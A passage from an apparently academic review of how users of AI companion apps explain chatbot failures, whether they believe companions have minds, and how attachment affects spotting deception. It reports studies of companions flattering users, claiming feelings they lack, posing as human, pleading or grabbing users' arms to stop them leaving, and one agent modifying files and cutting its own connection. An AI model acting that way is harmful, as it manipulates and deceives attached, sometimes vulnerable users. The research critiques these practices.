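The participants mostly saw chatbots as machines. When they explained their ratings of chatbots' capacity to think, remember or understand feelings, 66.47% of the responses described AI as a program or an information processor. (The percentages fit a total of 170 responses, slightly more than the final sample.) When asked separately about traits such as consciousness and free will, only about 3% described AI as humanlike. These were ordinary users judging a stranger's conversation, so attached users might answer differently. But seeing chatbots as machines did not stop people from caring how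 a chatbot apologised.

### What the company shows its customers

Companion companies encourage users to interpret a chatbot's behavior as a person's before anything goes wrong. Replika has advertised "the AI companion who cares", and its competitor Nomi "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul" (Muldoon and Parke, 2025, *Cruel companionship*). If the woman chose her companion because of a slogan like these, his question about her father will look like a failure to care.

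Some in-app messages use the same language to sell features. Muldoon and Parke describe users who received voice messages they had to pay to hear, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". A user who gets a curt reply the next day has a reason to suspect that the chatbot is embarrassed or regrets sending the message. Muldoon and Parke draw on advertisements and other people's research to criticise the industry, and did not test whether such messages change how users explain failures.

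The settings also describe a person. Creators on Character.AI can give a character a name, picture, greeting, voice and long description, according to *Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026). Users can also describe themselves. Anyone who has filled in these fields will naturally look to them for an explanation when the character behaves oddly, although the cause may be the size of the context window or a change of model.

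Memory screens can also mislead users because they show that a note exists, but not whether the model received it before writing a particular reply. If the woman opens a memory tab like Replika's and finds her father's death listed there, she could reasonably conclude that her companion knew about it and asked anyway.

The same companies also explain their chatbots in more mechanical terms, as Replika does on its help page on sentience. When Bell studied Character.AI in 2024, every conversation carried the reminder "Everything Characters say is made up!" The company later replaced this with a longer notice that the user was talking to a chatbot and not a real person. Character.AI's list of frequently asked questions included one from users who suspected that somebody was typing the replies.

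These notices cover whether a statement is true or whether a human wrote it, but not why a companion forgot something. A user can accept that everything her companion says is made up and still think he made up an excuse because he was ashamed.

Information about updates has a similar gap. A user who carefully read Replika's advice on updates, or OpenAI's statements about GPT-5, could learn that the chatbot's manner was likely to change, but not whether the update had caused the particular reply that hurt her.

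### What other users say

A user can learn from a forum whether the same thing has happened to other people. She also learns words for it, and those words often imply an explanation. Replika users say that an update has "lobotomized" a companion, or that the companion has the "post-update blues". "Lobotomized" suggests that someone has done permanent damage, which gives a newcomer who adopts the term a reason to protest. "Post-update blues" suggests a low mood that will pass, which is a reason to wait.

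Bell followed the main Character.AI forum on Reddit from June to August 2024 and found users blaming several parties for the same kinds of failure. One user complained that the developers would not fix "their damn dementia ai". Another blamed the characters' creators for "badly done bots". Others treated the bot as an actor who had forgotten which part it was playing. Bell emphasises that these last users hold the bot responsible and leave out the language model. She analysed selected posts closely and did not count them, so her study shows the range of explanations better than how common each one is.

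The forum was fairly good at correcting one mistake, the belief that users were talking to real people. Some users became convinced of this when, for example, a character suddenly broke off and wrote "wait what". Other members replied that it was a bot, "for the millionth time", or pointed to the company's notice. One worried user had run a sensible test, sending the same message to the same character from several phones, and found it "pretty obvious" that no people were involved.

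This mistake is easy to correct because users can check the predictions it leads to, and the company has publicly denied it. Even so, new members kept making it, and the user with the phones still expressed some doubt in the same post.

Theories about training are harder to check. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 posts from the same forum, made between October 2022 and March 2025. One user thought characters had become domineering because other people had put "their craziest fantasies into the chats". This may be partly right, since Bell reports that users' conversations and ratings help shape the characters. But a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might behave the same way even without other users' influence.

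Ma and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind for another complaint. A user had specified that a character was shorter than them, but he still "towers over" them. The researchers attribute this to a common phrase in romantic stories, which is plausible, but they did not test it either. Only someone with access to the model and its training records could settle such questions, so forum users can repeat a wrong answer for years without anyone being able to refute it.

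Members' practical advice is often better than their theories. They recommend detailed character descriptions, samples of dialogue, and editing or deleting a bad reply before continuing. One user wrote a summary of the story every four messages. Another explained that editing a reply brings the next one closer to what you want. Ma and colleagues report that users see editing as training the bot, but the model does not have to change for editing to work, because the edited text becomes part of the conversation that the model continues.

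Because the remedy works, users have little reason to question the theory behind it. They may find out that it is wrong only when they start a new conversation and the bot has "unlearned" everything. Someone on such a forum who believes that the woman's companion is ill could still give her the good advice to save a note about her father's death and check that it has an effect.

### The user as author

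Ma and colleagues describe users of Character.AI as both performers and directors. Users play a character of their own and shape the chatbot's character by describing it, correcting it and rewriting its lines. When one chatbot did not recognise its own first name, its user replied, "it's you silly". About 23% of the posts were about expecting a character to remember and follow the conversation. That figure is probably too high, because a language model sorted the posts, and in a sample of 400 it put 127 in the wider category of communication, while the researchers put 108 there.

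Someone who helped write a character can also feel responsible for what it does. Several posts suggest this, although Ma and colleagues paraphrased them to protect users' privacy. One user, who had given a character real quotations from the person it was based on, admitted that this made it "kind of a menace at times. Whoops?" Another warned that people who send only single-sentence replies should expect the bot to do the same. Short messages do make short replies more likely, so a user who finds her companion curt may have caused this herself.

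In a more painful case, a user role-played a scene with an unfaithful partner. The character said "you just weren't enough for me", and the user began to cry. Looking back, the user thought their problems with self-esteem had been apparent. But the user had chosen the scene, and such a character is likely to say something cruel. The user's insecurity may explain why the remark hurt so much, but not necessarily why the model wrote it.

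Ma and colleagues did not measure self-blame, so these posts cannot show how often writing a persona leads users to blame themselves. *Who's Sorry Now* offers a rough comparison with people who had not written one. About 12% of responses to the booking error attributed it to the user's input or behaviour, as did 10% for the biased advice and 4% for the invented citation. The share might be higher among people who wrote the persona themselves. Many people on Character.AI talk to characters that someone else created, so they can blame the creator instead. One user attributed a character's odd behaviour to a creator with "a really strong opinion" of the original. Researchers could test the effect of authorship by showing the same failure to people who use characters they created and people who use characters created by others.

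Forum advice may encourage users to blame themselves, even when the advice is wrong. One user recommended writing a full paragraph of personality traits and said this "always works". A reader who follows the advice and still gets a forgetful companion could easily conclude that she wrote the paragraph badly. The user whose character was very tall had described that height correctly, but it made no difference.

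Suppose the woman did describe her companion as sweet but scatterbrained when she created him. The word "scatterbrained" is then in the model's instructions for every reply, and it may make careless remarks a little more likely. She could delete it and feel that she had fixed the problem. But unless the program also gives the model a note about her father's death, the companion may ask about her father again next June.

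## Whether users believe what they say about their companions

Much of what researchers know about users' explanations comes from what users say in posts and interviews, and they may not mean it literally. Suppose the woman's companion answers her curtly one evening, and she tells a friend, "He was upset with me." She may believe that a computer program has feelings about her, or she may be speaking the way people do when they say that the sea is angry or that the printer hates them.

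### Four readings of one sentence

She may mean it literally, in which case she believes that the companion had a feeling about her and that this feeling caused the curt reply.

She may be pretending, as people do with characters in a game or a novel. If so, she means that he was upset within the story, just as Othello is jealous within the play.

It may be convenient shorthand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims. A chess player who says the computer "wants my queen" can predict its moves without knowing anything about its code. "He was upset" could likewise be a quick way of saying that his replies had turned curt and might stay that way for the evening. (Dennett himself thought that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs, so he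 would have objected to the word "shorthand".)

Or she may be in an unstable state between belief and disbelief. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) applies the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between belief" to chatbots. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a person who sincerely argues for equality but shows racial bias in tests of quick associations. It would be misleading to say either that he believes in equality or that he doesn't. Similarly, the woman might deny that a program can be upset, then apologise to it later that day.

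To judge whether a user believes what she says about her companion, it would be more informative to see how she responds to another explanation for its behavior, and whether she acts on her words when doing so means giving something up. Her tears would not settle the question, since people also cry at films.

| Reading | If she learns that a different model wrote the reply | In the rest of her life |
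|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | She changes her mind, or argues that he was upset about being replaced | She makes sacrifices for his feelings, such as cancelling a trip |
| Pretence | She drops the story or writes the new fact into it | She can start and stop at will, and her concern for him ends with the game |
| Shorthand | She switches to the technical description, because it predicts more | She can reword the sentence without losing anything she meant |
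| Unstable state | She accepts the explanation and may still feel rejected | What she says and does depends on the moment |

These tests are imperfect, because people also spend money and whole weekends on things they know are pretence. A user might also treat her companion as conscious to be on the safe side, without concluding that it is. Peters calls this acceptance and lists ten possible attitudes in all, some of which involve no opinion about the chatbot. Survey respondents may give the answer they think is expected, and a forum member may call a companion conscious out of loyalty to the forum.

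Questionnaires therefore rarely separate the four readings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) asked participants each week how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me", which someone could completely agree with under any of the readings.

### Users who built their own companions

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had set up or modified their companions' memory files, timers and tools themselves. This makes them a good test of whether people stop talking this way once they know how a companion works. Six had never programmed before. The women's relationships with their companions had lasted between three months and two years. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked about moments the women had found moving or surprising, how they understood the mechanisms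 behind those moments, and what they did when something broke.

One woman had set a timer that woke her companion while she was away. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, and after a scheduled wake-up, the companion looked through the school's website. She was very moved. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she said no, because only the waking was programmed, and "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

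She was right that nobody had programmed the visit to the website. The timer prompted the model to act, and the model produced the choice. Feng and colleagues found that participants saw autonomy in just this situation, where the setup doesn't specify what the model will do. But the mechanism doesn't establish that "he decided." María, who had much less technical knowledge, made the same inference when she thought her Replika had a mind of its own because it developed interests she hadn't given it.

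Another woman said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that with more ways to express itself "it feels more like a being with a soul and consciousness". This resembles an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after measuring shows they are equal. If that comparison is right, she is describing an impression she doesn't endorse rather than a belief. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon called this kind of behaviour *ethopoeia*. *Authenticity In The Age Of AI* (Lopez Torres, 2024) quotes their definition of it as responding to something as human "while knowing that the entity does not warrant human treatment".

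But an automatic response cannot explain everything the women did. One built a "desire system", a file for wishes her companion might never be able to fulfil, because she had come to see him as a partner whose wishes mattered. The woman with the timer wore herself out connecting an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals and keep some letters private from her. He used it only a few times, but she didn't regret the work. Shorthand is a poor explanation for this much effort. Literal belief would explain it, but so would respect for something that might have wishes, or a story she cared about deeply.

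### A bug that still hurts

Breakdowns give the best evidence of whether users believe what they say about their companions, because users can explain a failure either as a technical fault or as they would explain a person's behavior. One of the women felt hurt when her companion failed to understand or remember her, even though she identified these failures as engineering problems. "He himself isn't like that," she said, and added that "the rational and emotional sides are both there". She told him she was hurt, then discussed with him how to change the design so that it wouldn't happen again.

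Her hurt is evidence against shorthand, because people aren't usually hurt by something they say only for brevity. It also doesn't fit ordinary pretence well, because she doesn't seem to have been able to stop at will. The unstable state fits best, but the interview doesn't rule out that she literally believed he had feelings and a faulty memory, as a person might.

By saying "He himself isn't like that" and blaming the engineering, she could go on thinking of him as considerate. A Replika user interviewed by Manoli and colleagues did the same after something much worse. During role-play, her companion produced what she described as sexualised violence, which gave her nightmares for a few days. She said that when a Replika says something hurtful, she remembers that "this is not them" and that it comes "from programming they don't control". Members of AI-partner forums make a similar distinction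 when they blame updates. So a user who calls a failure a bug may still believe her companion has a mind, and may be defending its good character.

The other women reacted to breakdowns in various ways:

- One found that bugs in scheduled activation and tool use affected her mood a little but not the relationship.
- One made her companion's access to her computer read-only after it modified files and cut its own messaging connection.
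- One kept correcting a companion that chose the wrong tools, until she ran out of patience and talked more to another model.
- One suspected a change in the model when her companion stopped sounding like himself. She tried fixing the code and lowering her expectations, and eventually put the system aside for a while.

None of these four is reported to have taken the fault as deliberate. When files were at risk, the remedy was a technical lock rather than an appeal to the companion's conscience, which suggests that users stop explaining faults in human terms when practical damage is at stake. But people also take the car keys from a relative they love, so using a lock is still compatible with believing that the companion has a mind.

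Feng and colleagues recruited the women through their public posts about companions on a single social media platform, and did not verify what the women said about their systems. The interviews show that a person can understand the technology and still have a strong sense of someone being there, but not how common this is. People who built a companion and felt nothing were unlikely to have been invited.

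### Bounded personhood

Manoli and colleagues found a similar mixture among users of commercial services when they interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users from their survey for 45 to 90 minutes each. They use the term "bounded personhood" for a deep attachment to a chatbot combined with a refusal to grant it "real" human qualities.

One divorced man said that he and his Replika were married and had a virtual baby on the way. He also called this a "make-believe" world and said he was "not ready" to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but would hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it". Most participants explained such tensions by saying that conversations felt real while they lasted, and that doubts came when they stopped to think. If so, whether they said they believed would depend on when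 someone asked them.

A 50-year-old woman was discussing unconditional love with her Replika and asked whether he shouldn't advise her to delete the app if he loved her that way. He replied that he wanted a holiday of a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from his memory. She pleaded as if she had hurt him, but erasing the conversation treated him as software. This doesn't settle what she believed, because someone who literally believed their companion was a person might also be tempted to erase his memory of a quarrel.

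The term "bounded personhood" may overstate users' scepticism. About half of the Replika users interviewed credited their companion with genuine humanlike qualities, so the term better fits the other seven or eight. In the survey, 27.7% of Replika users said that AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. The question was about any existing robot or AI, not the person's own companion, and many respondents came from online fan groups for these chatbots. Still, literal belief is too common among Replika users to treat everything they say about their companions as figurative.

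### A month with "Day"

Interviews like these record what people already know and feel. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, instead gave people new information about a chatbot and observed how they responded. They built a companion called Day and had 22 adults, mostly in their twenties, chat with it for about a month. The consent form said that Day was a chatbot, but Day's instructions were to present itself as human.

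Before each session, one language model read the participant's entire chat history and wrote a psychological profile and a list of goals for the conversation. A second model used both to write Day's replies. On set dates, the second model's instructions switched between telling it to pursue one subject in depth and telling it to get "bored" and move on. Participants did not know any of this, and half of them felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda. One thought she had hurt Day's feelings and needed to make up for it.

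In a 40-minute interview at the end of the study, participants reread their own chats, looked at excerpts from other people's, and finally saw the profile, stored memories and goals. Half then became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, and now realised that this version of Day never went deeper with anyone. Another called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". A third was unmoved, and compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without thinking about how it works.

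Participants nevertheless kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 of the 22 still credited it with adapting to them. This is weaker evidence of a lasting belief than it may appear. Day had written goals, so "Day wanted depth" is fairly accurate shorthand, and seeing the goals gave participants better grounds for saying it. They also had only the rest of the interview to change how they had been talking about Day for a month. Yun and colleagues had no comparison group that never saw the goals, and they did not measure what people believed separately from what they said. The participants were paid volunteers who had to complete only eight short sessions, so few are likely to have become attached.

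The study also casts doubt on the common practice of judging users' beliefs by their pronouns. *"Death" of a Chatbot* took the pronouns users chose for a companion as a sign of how human they considered it. But 13 of Day's 22 users said only "it", and the woman who worried about its feelings also spoke of feeling bad "for it". Pronouns may be a better guide in English-language forums about romantic partners, where users choose "it" more deliberately.

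### Whether an unfounded belief can be excused

Peters thinks that whether to correct any users who literally believe their companions are conscious depends on the user. He starts from the view of most experts that there is little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. He concludes that someone who keeps believing otherwise despite the evidence is irrational, but may still be "epistemically innocent", a notion he takes from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti.

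An irrational belief is innocent in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, it must bring the person a significant epistemic benefit by helping them gain or keep knowledge and understanding, not merely cheer them up. Second, the person must be unable to get the same benefit from a less irrational belief, for example because they can't grasp it, find it too painful to adopt, or find it too alien to take seriously.

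Peters argues that two kinds of user can meet these conditions. The first is a newcomer who can't imagine how a machine could write such sentences. Believing the chatbot is conscious gives her a coherent explanation and the confidence to keep exploring. The second is a user who is bereaved, isolated or ill. If she thinks someone understands her, she may keep telling her life story, which helps her hold on to her memories and her sense of who she is. But a user who believes because it makes chatting more fun could easily think otherwise, as could a developer who knows the evidence but profits from the belief, and Peters considers both blameworthy.

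The woman whose father died could belong to the second group. Believing that her companion cares might keep her talking about her father.

But people seem to get such benefits without the belief. The man in the "make-believe" marriage felt more comfortable talking to his Replika than to most people, even though he doubted that she had thoughts at all. If pretence or half-belief would keep a grieving woman talking just as well, then she has a less irrational alternative and her belief isn't innocent. Peters concedes that users may not always need to attribute consciousness to a chatbot to feel less lonely or more confident, but he argues that it is easier for people to feel understood by something they believe can understand them. That is plausible, but his main evidence is that people who rated chatbots as more conscious also viewed them more favourably, and this association could have other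 explanations.

The objection doesn't defeat the argument for everyone, because the argument depends on the alternatives open to a particular person, and some people may be unable to treat a companion as make-believe. But innocence therefore has to be shown case by case. Comparing believers with pretenders in similar distress would help show which group keeps talking and remembering.

Believing that a companion has feelings may do little harm while he is kind. But when a technical fault makes him seem cold, a user who believes this takes the fault as a rejection and looks for what she did wrong. Peters warns that the harms of delusional beliefs may vastly outweigh their benefits, and advises referring people who hold them to mental-health experts. Calling a belief innocent means that the person isn't to blame for it, but she might still be better off without it.

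### What a reminder can correct

Some US states now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, but many attached users already know this. Feng and colleagues point out that all their participants knew they were dealing with an AI, and that knowing it did not weaken their sense of an independent other.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further in an opinion paper from February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They argue that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone if the chatbot is their only source of support.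 They fear that in the most extreme cases it could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own reality.

Some evidence supports the point about confiding. Four of Day's users said they told it more because it would not judge them, and one explained that "certain things are easier to say knowing that it's an AI". Some also disliked Day pretending to be human. One would have preferred it to say that it couldn't eat lunch, because its claim to have had a meal spoiled her immersion.

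The warning about harm is still a prediction, since the paper doesn't report a trial comparing users who received reminders with users who did not. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, she and Laestadius want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Both think reminders may be useful in some contexts, and Laestadius wants to know when the reminders should pause.

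Some users do need to be told that they are talking to a chatbot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites a persuasion experiment by Shi and colleagues (2020) in which some people took a chatbot for a human even though it was explicitly identified as a chatbot. The Character.AI users who suspected that a person was typing made the same mistake. Notices are meant for these people but evidently don't convince all of them. Krook also refers to growing evidence that such labels increase trust in a system, although they are intended to make users more careful.

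A reminder that the companion is an AI also leaves other beliefs unchanged. A Replika user who thinks that AI is already sentient can agree that her companion is an AI. If the woman is wrong that he was upset with her, she is mistaken about why one reply was curt. To correct that, the app would have to explain the reply, for example by telling her that a different model wrote it or that the program had retrieved no note about her father.

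The reactions of Day's users suggest how people might respond to such information. After seeing the goals and instructions, 12 of the 22 wanted their own controls, such as a way to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". But one man preferred not to know, because he would constantly be looking for the mechanics while he chatted. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend offering explanations on request. Feng and colleagues would also let users inspect and correct what a companion records about them, and leave its diary unread if they wish.

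A failure may hurt a user even when the explanation is correct and timely. The woman who described her companion's lapses as engineering problems already had that explanation and was still hurt, but she also knew that the design was what needed to change.

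## What these explanations do to the detection of deception

Suppose the woman's companion apologises for asking about Father's Day and says he has been thinking about her father all week. Unless her app runs the model on a timer, nothing ran for her between their conversations, so this is false. She could take it as the truth, as a kind thing to say, or as a line that keeps her paying. If she has already decided that he is devoted but scatterbrained, she will probably find it easy to believe him.

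Her folk theory may therefore affect whether she notices the next misleading message, as well as how she explains the failures she does notice. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, though mostly on people who had talked to a chatbot for only about fifteen minutes.

### Four kinds of misleading message

"Deception" usually implies an intention to mislead, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can have one. It is more practical to ask who gains when the user believes a message, and how she could find out that it is false.

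An innocent error benefits nobody. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), for example, a chatbot called Drew told people that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. This is a common misconception that a chatbot could easily repeat from its training text, and a user can look it up.

Drew also made a false claim about its own life when it said that Italian was its favourite cuisine. A user can recognise this as false just by remembering that software doesn't eat. Claims about feelings are harder to judge, because even experts have no agreed way to check them. Many users also enjoy claims about a companion's life as fiction, as Melissa does with her Replika's job, and those users are not being deceived.

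Flattery is praise or agreement that doesn't depend on whether the user is right. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 chats that members of companion forums had posted as screenshots, and found that the chatbots consistently affirmed users and mirrored their emotions. Some of that affirmation was presumably deserved, so a single compliment is little evidence of flattery. A user could test for flattery by arguing the opposite view on another day and seeing whether the companion agrees with that too.

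Finally, a message may serve the operator. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is a claim about feelings, but if it appears just as the user signs off, it also keeps her in an app that earns money from subscriptions or advertising. She has to think about the operator to recognise this, even though it never appears in the conversation.

### Truth bias and close partners

Truth bias is the tendency to take statements as honest whether or not they are. It is central to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people usually accept a statement without considering that it might be a lie, unless something prompts them to. This usually works well because most of what people tell each other is true, but it also leads them to believe the occasional liar.

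Levine lists several cues that can trigger suspicion: an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from someone else. An AI companion provides few of these cues. It has no obvious motive to lie, because the user doesn't see the company's interest. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are accurate, so the companion's manner reveals little. Its claims about its feelings rarely conflict with any fact the user could know.

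Companions contradict themselves, sometimes several times a day. If an attached user thinks of her companion as scatterbrained, she can dismiss a contradiction as another lapse, and she loses one of her few reasons to be suspicious. This is an inference from Levine's list. Forgetting is the right explanation for many contradictions, but it is equally plausible for those with other causes.

Closeness may make deception harder to detect. In 1986 the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks studied dating couples in which one partner gave a mixture of true and false answers and the other judged them. They proposed that as a relationship develops, partners become more confident that they can read each other, which leads them to presume honesty and so makes them less accurate at spotting lies. Their results were consistent with this. A user who has talked to her AI companion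 every night for two years may well have the same confidence, and Moon's finding that people were more lenient towards a computer they had confided in suggests that some of the effect could carry over.

Someone who knows her husband well might in principle learn how he behaves when he lies. But a language model produces true and false sentences in the same way. A companion may therefore have no tell for even the most observant user to learn, so attached users may have very little of this skill to lose.

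### More trusting, or worse at telling the difference

A person who catches fewer lies than before may have become more trusting, or worse at telling lies from honest statements. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two changes by using both the share of deceptive messages she calls deceptive (hits) and the share of honest messages she calls deceptive (false alarms). The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28.

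Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells the two kinds of message apart:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she calls a message deceptive:

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Imagine three users who each receive 1,000 messages, of which 100 are deceptive and 900 honest.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages caught, out of 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
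| Honest messages doubted, out of 900 | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| Share of her suspicions that are correct | 40% | 63% | 25% |
| Share of all messages judged correctly | 87% | 91% | 84% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.90 |

Suppose B and C once judged messages as A does, then grew attached to their companions. Both now miss 70 deceptions instead of 40. B can still tell honest messages from deceptive ones as well as before, but she needs more evidence to doubt her companion. C catches half as many deceptive messages as before but doubts just as many honest ones, so she has become worse at telling them apart.

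B judges more messages correctly than A, because honest messages are so common that a suspicious person is often wrong, so B isn't obviously worse off. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best criterion for someone with B's sensitivity would be ln(9)/1.53, or about 1.44, which is close to her own. A catches 30 more deceptions than B but also raises 72 more false alarms, so A's suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a deception is at least 2.4 times as bad as doubting an honest message. That is surely true of advice about medication, but probably not of a compliment on a poem.

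Users' explanations could produce either change. A user who concludes that her companion is basically honest may become like B. A user who attributes every inconsistency to her companion's moods may stop treating inconsistency as a clue and become like C. The two changes also need different remedies. A general warning to be careful might help B, but it would only make C accuse the companion more often.

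Real people start out much worse than A at distinguishing lies from truths. In a 2006 review of experiments on lie detection between humans, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.2.

To calculate these figures, researchers must include both honest and deceptive messages, know which is which, and record a verdict on each. Couples studies like McCornack and Parks's do this. Most chatbot experiments record how much people trust the chatbot or whether they change their minds, and neither measure can distinguish B from C.

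The example also holds the number of deceptive messages fixed, but an operator may adapt to its users. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a chatbot that can detect whether a user needs emotional support and is designed to keep the user talking either way. Suppose one user in five needs support, and users keep talking only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support that they need it, and to tell a quarter of the others the same. Then 40% of users keep talking, twice as many as if it always told the truth. If users required 80% certainty, it could mislead only about 6% of those who don't need support.

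In this model, users who are harder to convince receive more honest messages, so a user who becomes more trusting believes messages more readily and also receives less honest ones. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not reduce the average user's payoff, but they assume that she knows the chatbot's strategy and discounts its messages accordingly. An attached user who takes the messages at face value doesn't have that protection. The model is purely theoretical and uses no data from users.

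### When the chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to chat with Drew for about 15 minutes. After small talk, Drew made a false statement about nutrition or sleep, and participants rated how much they believed it. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage. All ratings used seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in false belief | Trust in Drew afterwards | Correlation between confiding in Drew and fall in belief |
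|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 0.38 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | −0.12 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | −0.02 |

The three corrections reduced the false belief about equally, and the differences in that column could easily be due to chance. But people trusted Drew significantly more if it had corrected itself. The self-correction group was also the only one in which social connection predicted how far people changed their minds. In that group, those who said they had confided more in Drew changed their minds more.

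Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging a chatbot's credibility. However, they measured trust only at the end, and every participant received a correction. The experiment therefore shows that trust differed between the groups, but not whether self-correction maintained or raised it, or whether the other corrections lowered it.

The result about social connection is weaker still. After the correction, participants reported how much they had confided in Drew, so those whom the correction had persuaded may have remembered the chat as more intimate. The analysis included only 33 to 36 people per group. In the self-correction group, measures of the relationship reportedly explain 82.5% of the variation in belief change, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.38. The published statistics are consistent with a regression without a constant term, which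 can greatly inflate this percentage.

Attached users also have far more to lose by doubting their AI companion than someone who has chatted with one for fifteen minutes, and they have probably seen it correct itself many times.

Several participants took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said that Drew's willingness to check its statements made it seem more honest. But the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, and Drew never took back its remark about Italian food. A companion that readily admits small factual errors could lead users to trust its claims about its feelings more than they should. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants did not then judge a mix of true and false messages.

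### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, so the most involved users give an app the most opportunities to respond to a goodbye.

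To see how apps do respond, the team had GPT-4o play the user on six of them. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the answers, 200 from each app. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative answers. On the other five apps, 37.4% of answers were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. (An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 43%.)

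This doesn't establish that companies designed the answers. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will cling to the user. A language model may also have learned from romantic fiction that people plead when someone leaves. But the company benefits either way, and Flourish's results suggest that an operator can avoid such answers.

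In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. A separate group of 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply instead of chatting, then rated the app.

| Answer to the farewell | Further messages sent to Jessie | Readers' intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
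|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (worded differently for the two groups) | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user by the arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative answers kept people talking for longer than the neutral one. People stayed out of curiosity after the promise of "one more thing", and sent extra messages out of anger after the more forceful answers. Enjoyment did not explain the longer conversations. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite about it. One person reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

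Readers rated all five answers, including the promise of one more thing, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral one. Yet that promise did not make them more inclined to leave the app or criticise it to others. In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation.

His remark and the ratings are compatible. The readers were not trying to leave a conversation, and the researchers prompted suspicion by asking them explicitly about manipulation. Somebody who wants to know what Jessie was about to say has had no such prompt. The ratings also compare the averages of different groups, so they show that people as a whole can tell such an answer from a neutral one when asked, but not how many people would notice it in their own chats.

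Recognising manipulation seems to help people resist it. According to a 2026 abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people who perceived a manipulative intent were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. An attached user who thinks "he has something to tell me" doesn't perceive that intent, and so may lack this defence. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was known to be attached.

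Some participants later discussed the experiment on Reddit. They called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and several compared it to a former friend or partner. They had noticed the pressure but attributed it to the chatbot's bad character rather than to a company's interests. So explaining a chatbot in human terms doesn't always hide manipulation, since people also know what manipulative partners are like. Whether it does may depend more on which human trait the user sees. An attached user might hear devotion in "I exist solely for you", which sounded needy to a stranger.

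She might also feel guilty, though these participants hardly did. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because guilt usually requires an established relationship. In a further experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, but a ten-minute difference doesn't show what would happen after two years. The experiments may therefore understate how strongly pleading affects attached users.

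### Whether warmth makes chatbots less accurate

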